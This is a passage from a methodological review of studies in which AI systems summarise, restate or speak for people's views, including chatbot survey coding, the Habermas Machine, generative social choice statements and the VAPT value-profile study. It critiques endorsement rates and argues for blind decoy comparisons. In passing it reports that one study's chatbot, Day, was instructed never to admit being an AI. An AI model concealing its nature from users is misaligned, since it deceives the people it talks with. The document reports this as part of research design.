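Another of their surveys gives a reason to doubt that agreeing with a text means it captured the person's own views, because people also agreed with texts based on other people's interviews. In April 2025 the AI interviewed 800 Americans about the policies of the second Trump administration, and the researchers turned the interviews into 35 short narratives about how a policy leads to a result. They then showed 300 new people only the narratives from their own side, either critical or supportive. Of the critics, 87.9% fully agreed that rising prices from tariffs were a major reason to expect bad outcomes. Among supporters, 47% fully agreed and 36.5% partially agreed with a narrative about tariffs creating jobs.

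The critics presumably did think that tariffs raise prices, so the result isn't a trick. The researchers chose common narratives matched to each person's side, not decoys, and asked about reasons in general. But the result shows how a project could get an endorsement rate of almost 90% by knowing only which side someone is on.

### Codes that respondents confirm on the spot

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues at NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, had a chatbot code open answers during the survey. Coding means assigning an answer to a category, which researchers usually do long after the survey is over. Respondents saw the chatbot's interpretation and could accept or correct it, and the researchers also had humans check it. A code such as "cost of living" is much shorter than a value statement, but the respondent's task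 is similar because in both cases they judge the AI's reading of what they said.

The survey ran over three days in July 2024. About 1,800 Americans from an online panel finished it, 601 in each of three groups. One group answered without follow-up questions, one received requests for more detail, and one received the codes. The questions were about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy and the reasons for it, respondents' main news sources, and their jobs.

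An earlier draft, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), contains the full wording. After a respondent answered the question about the most important problem, the chatbot said it had interpreted the answer as "generally being about" a category and asked whether that was correct. Respondents who said no, or whose answers the chatbot could not code, were given a list of categories to choose from.

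Afterwards, three human coders categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table compares how often respondents accepted the chatbot's codes with how often a majority of the coders did.

| Question | Respondents who said yes | Codes the human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view | 96% | 67% |
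| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

The respondents' rate stays between 92% and 96% while the coders' rate falls by 30 points. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to a question regardless of its content. They found another sign of it in the lists, where respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time but coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers.

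The coders can be wrong, which weakens the conclusion a little. Someone who writes "contractor" knows more about their job than a coder who sees only that word, so some of the gap must come from respondents who were right and coders who were guessing. But that can't easily explain the result for economic reasons, where the coders had the person's explanation and still rejected a third of the codes.

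The wording of the chatbot's questions may explain part of the disagreement between respondents and coders. To check a respondent's reasons for their view of the economy, the chatbot asked whether it was right to interpret "one of your reasons" as being about, say, wages. Someone with several complaints about the economy can accept almost any such interpretation. The chatbot also asked whether the person meant that conditions were more negative than positive. That question named an alternative, and respondents and coders nearly agreed on it.

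The 96% also excludes people whose answers the chatbot failed to code. Counting them as failures lowers the rate from 96% to 74% for the most important problem and from 93% to 66% for news sources. One could truthfully report that the chatbot got 93%, 66% or 61% of news answers right, depending on which respondents are counted and who judges the coding.

The respondents who said no were mostly making small corrections, for example from jobs to inflation. The chatbot ran on a model derived from GPT-3, which was already old in 2024. A current model would make fewer mistakes, which would raise the coders' figure. It wouldn't change respondents' readiness to say yes, so their figure would stay much the same, but more of the yes answers would be correct.

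To reduce the bias, Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with the full list of categories, with the chatbot's choice already marked. People would then at least see the alternatives. The mark would also nudge them toward the chatbot's choice, so it would be worth testing this format against a list with nothing marked.

Dropout was modest. According to the draft's table, 43 people left the group without follow-ups, 64 left the group asked to confirm codes, and 88 left the group asked for more detail. The draft's text assigns the 88 to the confirmation group, but the table fits better with the finding that confirmation didn't noticeably increase dropout. By the table's count, about one in ten people who started the confirmation version quit. Barari and colleagues warn that dropout almost certainly makes the ratings at the end of the survey too favourable.

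### One-sentence restatements in persuasion experiments

Some persuasion experiments depend on a model restating a participant's view correctly, because the rest of the experiment is about the restated view. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) tailored its experiments to the issue each participant cared about most. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether talking to a chatbot weakens belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described in their own words a theory they believed, and a model condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

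The first rating is a partial check on the restatement, since a person who doesn't recognise the sentence can give it a low number. But people are rating whether the sentence is true, not whether it is what they meant. Someone who half-believes a theory and someone whose theory the model has garbled could both answer 30. If researchers exclude low ratings in order to study believers, they also exclude the people whom the model misunderstood, and its restatements will look more accurate than they were.

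An error is harder to detect when the model's sentence is broader than what the person wrote but they still agree with it. Suppose someone writes that a particular agency covered up a particular event, and the model's sentence is that the government hides things from the public. The person may well believe the broader claim more strongly than their own, so they would rate it highly and the experiment would continue with it. This may not matter much for measuring persuasion, because the same sentence appears before and after. But the rating is little evidence that a model can put someone's view into a sentence, unless a separate question asks whether the sentence says what they meant.

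## Deliberation pilots in which an AI writes one statement for a group

Deliberation pilots aim for wide agreement with a single group statement, usually among people who disagree, whereas Geiecke and Jaravel got wide agreement with narratives drawn from people on the same political side.

A group statement has to make room for other people's views, so researchers ask members whether they agree with it or how well it captures their viewpoint, rather than whether it describes them. One person can answer the first two questions differently. For example, someone might oppose letting 16-year-olds vote because they fear that parties would start campaigning in schools. They may agree with every sentence of a statement that calls for better civics lessons and leaves the voting age open, but it captures their viewpoint poorly because it omits their objection.

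Members can't edit the statement themselves, because a group of five would end up with five versions. Each member can write a critique, which the AI weighs against everyone else's. If a member asks for a change, the AI may make it, make part of it, or revise the text in the opposite direction. After that, the member can only object by giving the statement a low rating.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of this sort at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of usually five UK residents, who never spoke to each other, spent about an hour on three questions, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. Each question went through these steps:

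1. Members had five minutes to write down their opinion in private. They wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and software combined the predicted rankings as if counting a ranked-choice election. The machine repeated this to give the group several winning drafts.
3. Members rated how far they agreed with each statement and how good its argument was, and then ranked the statements. Their real rankings decided the winner.
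4. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner.
5. The machine drafted new statements using the critiques, and members rated and ranked those.
6. Members chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one, and answered a short survey.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers ran 75 groups with a sixth member, whom they picked at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. These groups had no critique stage. Members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time.

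*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, but that figure is a share of comparisons, and each group made several. The original article's abstract attributes the preference to all 5,734 participants in the project, although only about 360 people compared the AI's statements with a mediator's.

It also measures preference, not endorsement. Members rated their agreement separately, and the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as large for the machine's statements as for the mediators'. The article charts the ratings, but its main text doesn't give the share of members who agreed. If half had agreed with a mediator's statement, the 1.36 ratio would put agreement with the machine's at about 58%.

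Part of the machine's lead came from length, since members liked longer statements and the machine's averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators'. The difference in agreement remained after the researchers controlled for this. A separate group of 155 outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's.

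### What the critiques changed

In three further samples, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a later text because they have put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never received the critiques. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't. So their objections had some effect on the text, unlike those of the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card.

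In the survey after each question, members chose whether their own original opinion or the final group statement best expressed their current perspective. They picked the group statement two-thirds of the time. The Meaning Alignment Institute made a similar claim about values cards.

Some of these people had changed their minds. Members said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of cases. But they reported no change in 60% of cases, and in at least 27% of cases a member must have reported no change and still preferred the group's text to their own. Those members had written their paragraph in five minutes, so the AI may have expressed their view better than they had. They may also have picked the more polished text. The survey offered only the two texts, so it can't show how many members thought neither was good.

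The researchers used a measure based on text to check how much weight the machine gave to members in the minority. They converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If M is the majority's average position on this line and m is the minority's, then:

position of the group statement = (1 − w) × M + w × m

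The weight w was 0.29 for the first statements, which matches the average size of the minority, 29%, and rose to 0.36 for the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the machine gives dissenting views extra weight after the critiques.

However, the minority's measured weight could also have risen because the critiques made the statements blander. A statement that avoids the disputed question would probably land near the middle of the line, where w is 0.5. Outsiders judged the statements informative, but that doesn't rule out this explanation because the statements they judged came from the experiment without critiques. The weight also doesn't measure how dissenters felt about the text.

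### Later assessments

The researchers repeated the procedure with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population. Members endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier samples and again preferred the revised ones. The researchers recruited most of their 5,734 participants through an online platform without matching them to the population, though Sharoff's *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as representative.

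Sharoff also cites a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The survey didn't show anyone an AI's statement. Still, people who would object to a machine speaking for their group may not join such a group, in which case the ratings would not include their objections.

Other critics question whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which treats consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not its target. On this view, a high endorsement rate could be a bad sign if the machine got it by ending a disagreement that people needed to have.

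In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the machine's developers, who had tested groups of up to five, warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest splitting 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages. Members could check the text at every stage, but someone would still have to ask them whether the final version represents them.

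### Five statements for a hundred people

A group that disagrees deeply may not need to share one statement. In the main experiment in *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five statements about abortion, each meant to represent a fifth of the population.

One hundred US residents described their views in their own words. Software grouped people with similar views, and GPT-4o wrote a candidate statement for each group, in the first person, as if one imaginary person held exactly those beliefs. The model also predicted how each participant would rate each candidate. The process ranked the candidates by their twentieth-highest predicted rating and kept the top one. It then set aside the 20 people predicted to rate that statement highest, and repeated this with the rest until it had five statements.

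The researchers then recruited 100 new people, who rated these five statements and five others. GPT-4o had written the others using a simpler method, reading all the responses and producing five statements in one go. For each set, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. The table shows how people rated the statements they were matched with.

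| How well the statement captured their viewpoint | Full process | GPT-4o in one go |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally | 54 | 50 |
| Excellently | 30 | 28 |
| Very well or well | 15 | 19 |
| Less than well | 1 | 3 |

84 of 100 people gave one of the top two ratings to a statement that the AI wrote entirely from strangers' responses. On a subject as familiar as abortion, a project could therefore reach that rate by giving people five statements to choose from, without interviewing them.

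However, the high ratings depend heavily on having several statements to match people with. People rated their matched statement 5.31 out of 6 on average, but the average across all ten was 2.74, which implies about 2.5 for the other nine. This difference isn't a proper measure of how well people distinguish their own statement from the others, because the researchers used the same ratings to do the matching. A person who happened to rate one statement generously was more likely to be matched with it.

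The five statements also cover fewer than five positions, because three of them defend legal abortion in nearly the same terms, and people rated those three much alike. The statements therefore show which side a person is on more than that person's particular views. In the first sample, about eight people came closest to an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards, but no statement in the final set takes that position. Even so, no single statement from the simpler method would have won over more than six people in the fresh sample.

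The 2025 follow-up to *Generative Social Choice*, by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, lets the organiser set a word limit for the whole set of statements. The researchers applied their method to drug reviews and to comments on improving a city, and it beat four alternatives on predicted user satisfaction. A model made those predictions from the existing texts, and nobody asked the people who had written them. In the abortion study, such predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. That is accurate enough to tell supporters from opponents, but the error is almost as large as the one-point gap between "very well" and "excellently".

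### Collective dialogues in a war

For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) ran dialogues with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They used Remesh, a platform on which people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Software estimates the votes that people didn't have time to cast.

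The researchers then picked out answers with support on all sides. One of their measures was the lowest rate of agreement in any group:

support for a statement = the smallest of its agreement rates among Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza

With this measure, a large group can't outvote a small one. A GPT-4 model turned the selected answers into a few well-worded statements and was instructed to keep the participants' own phrases. Native speakers compared the statements with the original answers, and representatives of all sides reviewed them. All participants then voted on every statement, so no votes were estimated.

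Around 120 people took part in the joint phase. Each of the five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement on every side, and the lowest agreement for any of the ten published statements was 84%. Participants on all sides ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first.

These are high figures for such a conflict, but everyone who voted was a peacebuilder, and the researchers stress that the results don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. The statements in the final vote had also already been selected for agreement, and the researchers published only some of the results. With about 120 people in three groups, the smallest group had at most about 40, so one vote there could change its rate by about 2.5 points or more.

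Konya and colleagues give a clear example of a text that people seemed to agree on until they discussed what it meant. The Israeli Jewish participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7th" as something they would not accept from the other side. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the list, some worried that this would also forbid explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes. The earlier votes could not have revealed this problem, because people can vote for the same sentence while interpreting it differently.

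The method grew out of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, a 2023 programme that also helped to fund generative social choice. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme's ten projects and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the teams shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and they call for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Outside scrutiny is useful here because in all the pilots in this section, the people who built the process also measured how well participants liked the result.

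### Drafts that speak for one participant

An AI can also help each participant make their own case. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested wording for their messages. The person could accept, modify or ignore each suggestion. Their partners reported better conversations, and policy positions did not change. These results don't show whether the messages still expressed the sender's point, because a politer message can improve a conversation either way.

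In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 people in which an AI interviewed people by voice for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work policy. A model then predicted how strongly each person would support a proposal, such as a higher minimum wage, and placed them on a chart with everyone else. People could read a short biography the model had written about them and click "Disagree with prediction?" to correct their position.

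A count of those clicks would be hard to interpret by itself, because someone who doesn't click may agree, may not care, or may not have noticed the button. But participants voted on each proposal before they saw the chart, so the researchers can compare each prediction with the person's own vote. A wrong prediction that the person didn't correct would be close to a false acceptance. Few designs in this field include such a check.

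Sharoff suggests that language models could turn people's personal stories into the formal arguments that public bodies expect. In an EU project he describes, 92% to 96% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. Those readers would have to approve submissions written in the same kind of language, so unless they also get a plain version to check, their approval is weak evidence that a submission expresses what they meant.

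Checking also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators speed up the mediation, but participants must still read, write and come back. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That would save the most effort if people stopped reviewing what their representatives said, but then there would be no endorsement rate to report.

### Accurate statements or agreeable ones

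Optimizing a statement for agreement favors leaving out whatever people disagree about, especially in large groups. If members accept or reject a claim independently, a claim that 87% of the population accepts has about a 50% chance of being accepted by everyone in a group of five. For the same chance in a group of 1,000, 99.93% of the population must accept the claim. Few claims about public policy are that popular, and those that are usually don't need deliberation.

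The systems in these pilots don't require unanimity, which reduces the pressure to leave out disputed points. The Habermas Machine's simulated election can choose a draft that three members like and two dislike. But the machine still picks a draft by predicting which one members will approve of, and according to its developers this step contributed most to the high endorsement. In the abortion study, GPT-4o had explicit instructions to please the least satisfied person and to omit anything on which people fundamentally disagreed. One of the resulting statements allows abortion when the mother's life is in danger, and early in pregnancy in cases of rape or incest. It doesn't address whether abortion should be legal otherwise, which is the main dispute.

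The abortion study also has the best evidence that people weren't endorsing statements just because they were vague. People matched with the statement against abortion were very critical of the three statements in favour, and the median rating across all ten statements was only "moderately". If the statements had been vague enough to suit everyone, they would all have been rated highly. The peacebuilders' statements are more mixed. Their demands for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages are specific, but people with incompatible solutions in mind could all vote for their demand for an international fund to build the foundations of "a comprehensive long-term solution".

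People may also endorse a group statement because they think it describes the discussion fairly, including the parts they disagree with. Tessler and colleagues accept this possibility and call it a kind of "settled disagreement". The experiment by Fulay and colleagues suggests that this happens. Every participant saw decisions that went against their own votes, and those who had explored other people's experiences on the chart still rated the process as more legitimate.

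A decoy statement would help to separate these explanations. The citizens' assembly would have been a good place for one, because its 200 members, in about 40 groups of five, all discussed the same nine questions. Each member could have rated their own group's statement on the minimum wage and another group's, without knowing which was which. Equal ratings would mean that the machine had written something most British groups would accept, and that the members' own paragraphs and critiques had added little. The clearest test would pair groups that started with opposite majorities. Brexit would be a good question for this, because members' positions on it didn't change during the assembly, so persuasion would be an unlikely reason for them to like the other side's statement.

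## Blind comparisons with profiles made for no one or for an opposite

A decoy is easier to make for one person than for a group, because researchers can invert the person's own profile or fill one in at random. Yun and colleagues did both after participants had chatted with a bot for about a month. In their procedure, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), people judge some of an AI's work knowing where it came from and some blind.

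The 20 participants were 20 to 29 years old, and the researchers recruited them through their own personal and professional networks. The bot, called Day, had instructions never to admit to being an AI. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days, although one person's chats spanned a week and another's more than seven weeks. Day's own instructions didn't mention values. But the chats were a little less casual than they seemed, because before each session another model read the earlier chats and wrote notes to steer the next one, and one version of that model's prompt included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values".

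Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and participants rate how similar they are to that person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The answers give scores for 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for nature. The researchers judged the AI against these scores.

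### A map that 18 of 20 called accurate

In the first stage of the interview, participants explored a map of their own chats. A model had picked out about 110 topics per person, sorted them into six areas of life, such as work and leisure, and scored how positive or negative the person seemed about each topic. Clicking on a topic showed the model's reasoning and the messages behind it.

In the closing survey, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that "the values graph accurately represented my values". The average answer was 3.95 out of 5, so most of the 18 must have chosen 4. Judging from the published spread, only about two chose 5.

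Nobody saw another map for comparison, and this one was hard to disagree with because its topics came from things people had written, such as one participant's "barking habit" with her boyfriend. Such a list can be accurate without showing how much each topic matters to the person. One participant pointed out that if she only ever talked about her job, the AI's impression of her would come from that one part of her life. The survey statement was about values, but people were probably judging the topics as well.

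### Answers written in the participant's name

For the second stage, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions, about the responsibilities of the wealthy and about community versus individual freedom, were the same for everyone. Each participant had written the other three, as questions they would ask to find out whether someone would make a good friend. These ranged from what love means to the airspeed velocity of an unladen swallow.

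Each question came with four unlabelled answers in random order. The model wrote one from its notes on the person's chats, one from the person's 19 questionnaire scores, one from random scores, and one to oppose the person's views while staying believable. Participants rated each answer on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 6 and saw the labels only after rating them all.

| Answer written from | Mean rating, personal questions | Published overall score | Gap to random | Gap to opposite |
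|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 | 77% | 26 points | 42 points |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 | 73% | 22 points | 38 points |
| Random scores | 3.70 | 51% | | |
| The person's opposite | 2.27 | 35% | | |

The overall scores look like shares of people, but they are averages on a different scale:

rescaled score = (mean rating − 1) / 5 × 100

An answer that everyone rated 3, "a little like me", would score 40%, and one that everyone rated 5, "like me", would score 80%. The 77% therefore reflects an average rating just under "like me", not an endorsement rate. The discrimination gaps in the table are also differences between average ratings. The published means and spreads imply that, as a rough minimum, two-thirds of the ratings for chat-based answers to the personal questions were 4 or higher.

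The overall scores also weight the three personal questions together the same as each shared question. If all five questions counted equally, the opposite would score 31% instead of 35%, and the other scores would barely change.

The 26-point gap between chat-based and random answers reflects more than values, because the chat-based answers could also imitate how a person types and mention facts about them. One participant noticed that hers brought up national parks and a fear of heights. The researchers accept that "like me" covers both voice and opinion. Some participants said they believed an answer but would never put it that way.

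The gap between questionnaire-based and random answers is a better test of values. The model wrote both from 19 scores without seeing the chats, so neither could mention personal details from them, such as a fear of heights. The answers differed in whether the scores belonged to the participant, and the gap was still 22 points, or about 1.1 points on the six-point scale. People can evidently recognise their own priorities when a model puts them into words. But the participants had supplied those scores themselves, so the study's cleanest gap shows that a model can write from a known profile, and is little evidence that it can work out the profile from casual chats. Chat-based answers scored four points higher than questionnaire-based ones, but that is a fifth of a point on the six-point scale, too small to mean much with 20 people.

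Both decoys were also fairly easy to reject. In one published example, the chat-based answer about community begins "Hmm, that's a tough one", while the opposite answer is in stiff, formal prose, so participants could have told them apart by tone alone. The random answers in the same example come from someone who mostly wants to have fun and avoid drama. Answers written from another participant's scores would have been a harder test.

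### Why people gave decoys good marks

Random answers averaged 3.6, above "a little like me". Some participants said they gave middling scores to these answers for being "nice", or so general that they could "encompass any kind of value". Others thought that a decent line was there by chance. An answer written for nobody could thus score about halfway up the scale by being agreeable and general.

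Two participants, P6 and P12, gave high marks to both the chat-based answer and its opposite. P6 gave both a 6 and said they didn't contradict each other, because they brought out different sides of him. P12 rated both answers highly on his own question about good and evil. He said he doesn't use the question to sort people into camps and only wants to hear what they associate with it. The discrimination gap counts a high rating for the opposite as a failure to tell the two answers apart, but some people hold both views.

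The strength of a value mattered to participants as much as its content. P12 called one of the AI's scores "a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give". P3 was impressed that the model gave him a 5 and not a 6 for wanting his country to be secure, since he had also talked about the horrors involved. P19 rated himself 2 on wanting the power to make people do what he wants, but the model gave him a 5, partly because he had enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot. A value statement that lists what someone cares about without saying how much avoids this kind of objection.

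### A choice between two charts

For the last stage, a model first answered all 57 questionnaire items for each participant, using only their chats. Participants then chose blind between pairs of charts showing the 19 values. In the opposite charts, a value two points above the person's average appears two points below it.

The paper gives counts only for the choice between the questionnaire chart and the AI's chart, which involves no decoy. Fifteen of the 20 participants (75%) chose the questionnaire chart, and five chose the AI's. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so participants probably preferred the questionnaire chart.

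Yun and colleagues describe the other five as a notable minority who found the AI's version more accurate. That may be too generous to the AI, because 15 to 5 is also the expected result if half of the participants recognised their own answers and the rest guessed. Some of the five had specific reasons. P2 realised from the model's reasoning that she had misread some items, and P5 thought that, as a Korean, she tended to choose the middle of the scale. The record of choices may also contain errors. The paper lists P13 among those who chose the questionnaire chart, but quotes him as saying that the AI's was "even better than the one based on my survey". He may have changed his mind after the labels appeared.

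The AI's answers to the questionnaire were identical to the participants' own 30.1% of the time and within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would give identical answers 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. Real answers bunch together, so chance agreement would be higher than that.

On the importance of forming one's own ideas, the AI's ratings were within one point of the participants' 74.6% of the time, but its weighted kappa was only 0.01. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Nearly everyone probably rated independent thinking highly, so a model could get close without reading any chats. On humility, the AI was within one point only 58.7% of the time, but its kappa was 0.48, the highest for any value.

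Each percentage in this comparison corresponds to a whole number out of 63, which is three items for each of 21 people. The figures seem to include one more person than the 20 participants.

### The participant who gave up his own answer

P6 had rated himself 5 on the questionnaire for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The AI, answering as P6, gave a 2 and explained that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. When P6 read the explanation, he accepted it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

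Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. The AI had taken P6's silence on the subject as a sign that he didn't value it. That silence was especially weak evidence because he had sent only 70 messages, fewer than anyone else. The explanation was also written as if by him, which may have made it easier for him to adopt as his own thought.

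It is also possible that both scores were reasonable. The questionnaire asks what is important to a person, while the AI judged what was on P6's mind, and someone can want a stable country without ever thinking about it. P9 had a similar disagreement with the AI about caring for nature, which she scored 5 and the AI scored 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she does little for the cause, but insisted that she cares about nature a lot. P6 seems to have lost sight of that distinction. Nobody had planted a wrong answer, as researchers do in experiments on false acceptance, so there is no way to confirm what he really valued.

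In the blind comparison, P6 chose his questionnaire chart over the AI's. He sided with the AI on this item only after reading its reasoning. He also suspected that people flatter themselves in surveys, and thought the AI sometimes captured his real position better than he did. Researchers who want people's own judgments should therefore collect them before showing any explanation.

People's answers to the questionnaire can also change. In an experiment with 200 people, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language model temporarily shifted their priorities on the same questionnaire toward personal concerns. Someone who answers the questionnaire and then chats with a bot may hold slightly different views by the end.

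The study had only 20 participants, so each person counts for five percentage points, and Yun and colleagues offer their agreement figures only as descriptive benchmarks. The participants averaged 23 years old and were comfortable with technology. Many were starting degrees or careers or moving countries, and people in such transitions may be unusually open to a new account of who they are. Participants gave their opinions during a long video call with the research team. They all went through the stages in the same order, so being impressed by the map may have affected their later judgments.

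### Generic text as a harder decoy

The closest parallel to VAPT is a study of communication style rather than values. For *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), 20 employees of one large organisation exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. A model used these to rate each person on 92 statements from a standard inventory of communication styles. It then wrote replies for ten workplace situations, which mentioned the person's own teams and tools. Participants ranked three unlabelled replies for each situation and rated how well each matched them.

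| Reply written from | Ranked first (of 200) | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI-inferred profile, with examples from the person's messages | 85 (42.5%) | 3.33 |
| The situation alone | 65 (32.5%) | 3.09 |
| The person's own ratings on the inventory | 50 (25.0%) | 2.95 |

The reply written from the situation alone is a decoy, because the model had no information about the person's style. The reply written from the AI-inferred profile was ranked first more often, by ten percentage points, and its average rating was 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale. The rating difference barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the ranking difference doesn't reach it. On the rescaled measure Yun and colleagues used, the rating difference comes to 6 points, compared with their 26-point gap between chat-based and random answers.

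The two studies measured different things, but their decoys probably explain part of the difference in their results. The random answers in VAPT stated definite positions that the person often didn't hold, whereas a generic work message contains less to object to. In ASPECT, all three replies were also written for situations that included details of the person's own workplace, so those details didn't favour the AI-inferred profile as much as personal facts did in VAPT. However, that profile still came with examples from the person's own messages.

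One participant said they would sometimes choose the generic reply because nobody minds that a generic Halloween mask doesn't fit, but a mask moulded badly to one's own face is deeply uncomfortable. A specific statement can be wrong in more ways than a bland one, so people may reject a text that is mostly right about them and accept one that says almost nothing. Ten participants favoured the AI-inferred profile, four the generic replies and two the replies from their own ratings, while four had no clear preference.

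Shang and colleagues also provide some evidence on how often people give up their own answers as P6 did. Before judging the replies, participants compared the AI's ratings with their own and read the evidence for them. The researchers sorted 411 of these reviews by outcome:

- In 141, the participant agreed with the AI.
- In 142, they defended their own rating.
- In 42, they settled on something in between.
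- In 31, they adopted the AI's rating.
- In 55, they made no clear decision.

With the AI's evidence in front of them, participants still kept their own rating in 66% of the 215 disagreements with a clear outcome. They compromised in 20% and gave way in 14%. These figures are approximate, because the researchers say some cases were borderline, and elsewhere they count 99 reviews as seeking a middle ground.

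ASPECT also gave low scores when it found no evidence of a trait, much as the AI did with P6. This worked reasonably well for anger, because people who never snap at colleagues leave no record of doing so. It works less well for things people care about but rarely mention at work.

### Studies that used other checks

Other recent studies lack a decoy or don't ask the person at all. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 ChatGPT users rated a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories, and they gave 77.2% of these a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. This is a share of inferences, so it isn't directly comparable to the 77% in VAPT, which is a rescaled average. Participants knew where the inferences came from and saw no decoys. They had chosen about half of the inferences because those stood out to them, and the system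 had picked the rest as the most sensitive.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used 20 friends and colleagues of one researcher as judges. They chatted with the researcher and with an AI that imitated the researcher based on ten years of messages. They correctly picked the human in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily happen by guessing. Friends can judge whether an AI sounds like the person, but not whether it is correct about values the person has never discussed.

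Two studies evaluated models without asking participants for a verdict, so no one could say yes out of politeness. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, had a model write people's moral profiles from role-playing games, then tested how well it could use the profiles to predict the same people's answers to new dilemmas. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used automated measures to score how well a model's advice matched the priorities people had reported on Schwartz's questionnaire.

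Like endorsements, predictions need a baseline, which can come from a model given no information about the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies in which models predicted people's answers after receiving each person's responses to more than 500 earlier questions. The predictions correlated only weakly with people's actual answers (0.20 on average) and were only modestly more accurate than the same model's predictions without any information about the person.

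## Records of what users edit or delete in AI-written preference summaries

People can also judge an AI's description of them by changing it. A music service, video feed or chatbot can show users a plain-language summary of their preferences and let them correct it. A log of these corrections would show what people do when no researcher is asking them questions. Few studies publish such a log. Most report ratings, and several describe an edit button without saying how often anyone used it.

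### Music profiles

For *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) studied 64 volunteers who worked at the streaming service Deezer. Three language models each wrote four short profiles of every volunteer, using 15 much-played tracks from the past month, three months, six months or year. The volunteers rated these 12 profiles in random order, mixed with five decoys that described other users, by answering "How well does the following description match your music taste?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

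People rated their own profiles higher than the decoys, although the article shows this only in a chart. The rest of the analysis uses a discrimination gap for each profile, which is the person's rating of that profile minus their median rating of the five decoys.

The gap was smaller for people who listen widely than for people with narrow tastes, which 15 tracks can represent more easily. It was also smaller for younger people and for those who listen to newer songs. With all three models, profiles with a lot of rap did worse and profiles with a lot of metal did better, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breadth of taste and long-term listening. They can't tell whether the problem with rap lies in the track data or in the models. These patterns are tentative because the study covered 64 people from one company, but an average rating would have hidden them.

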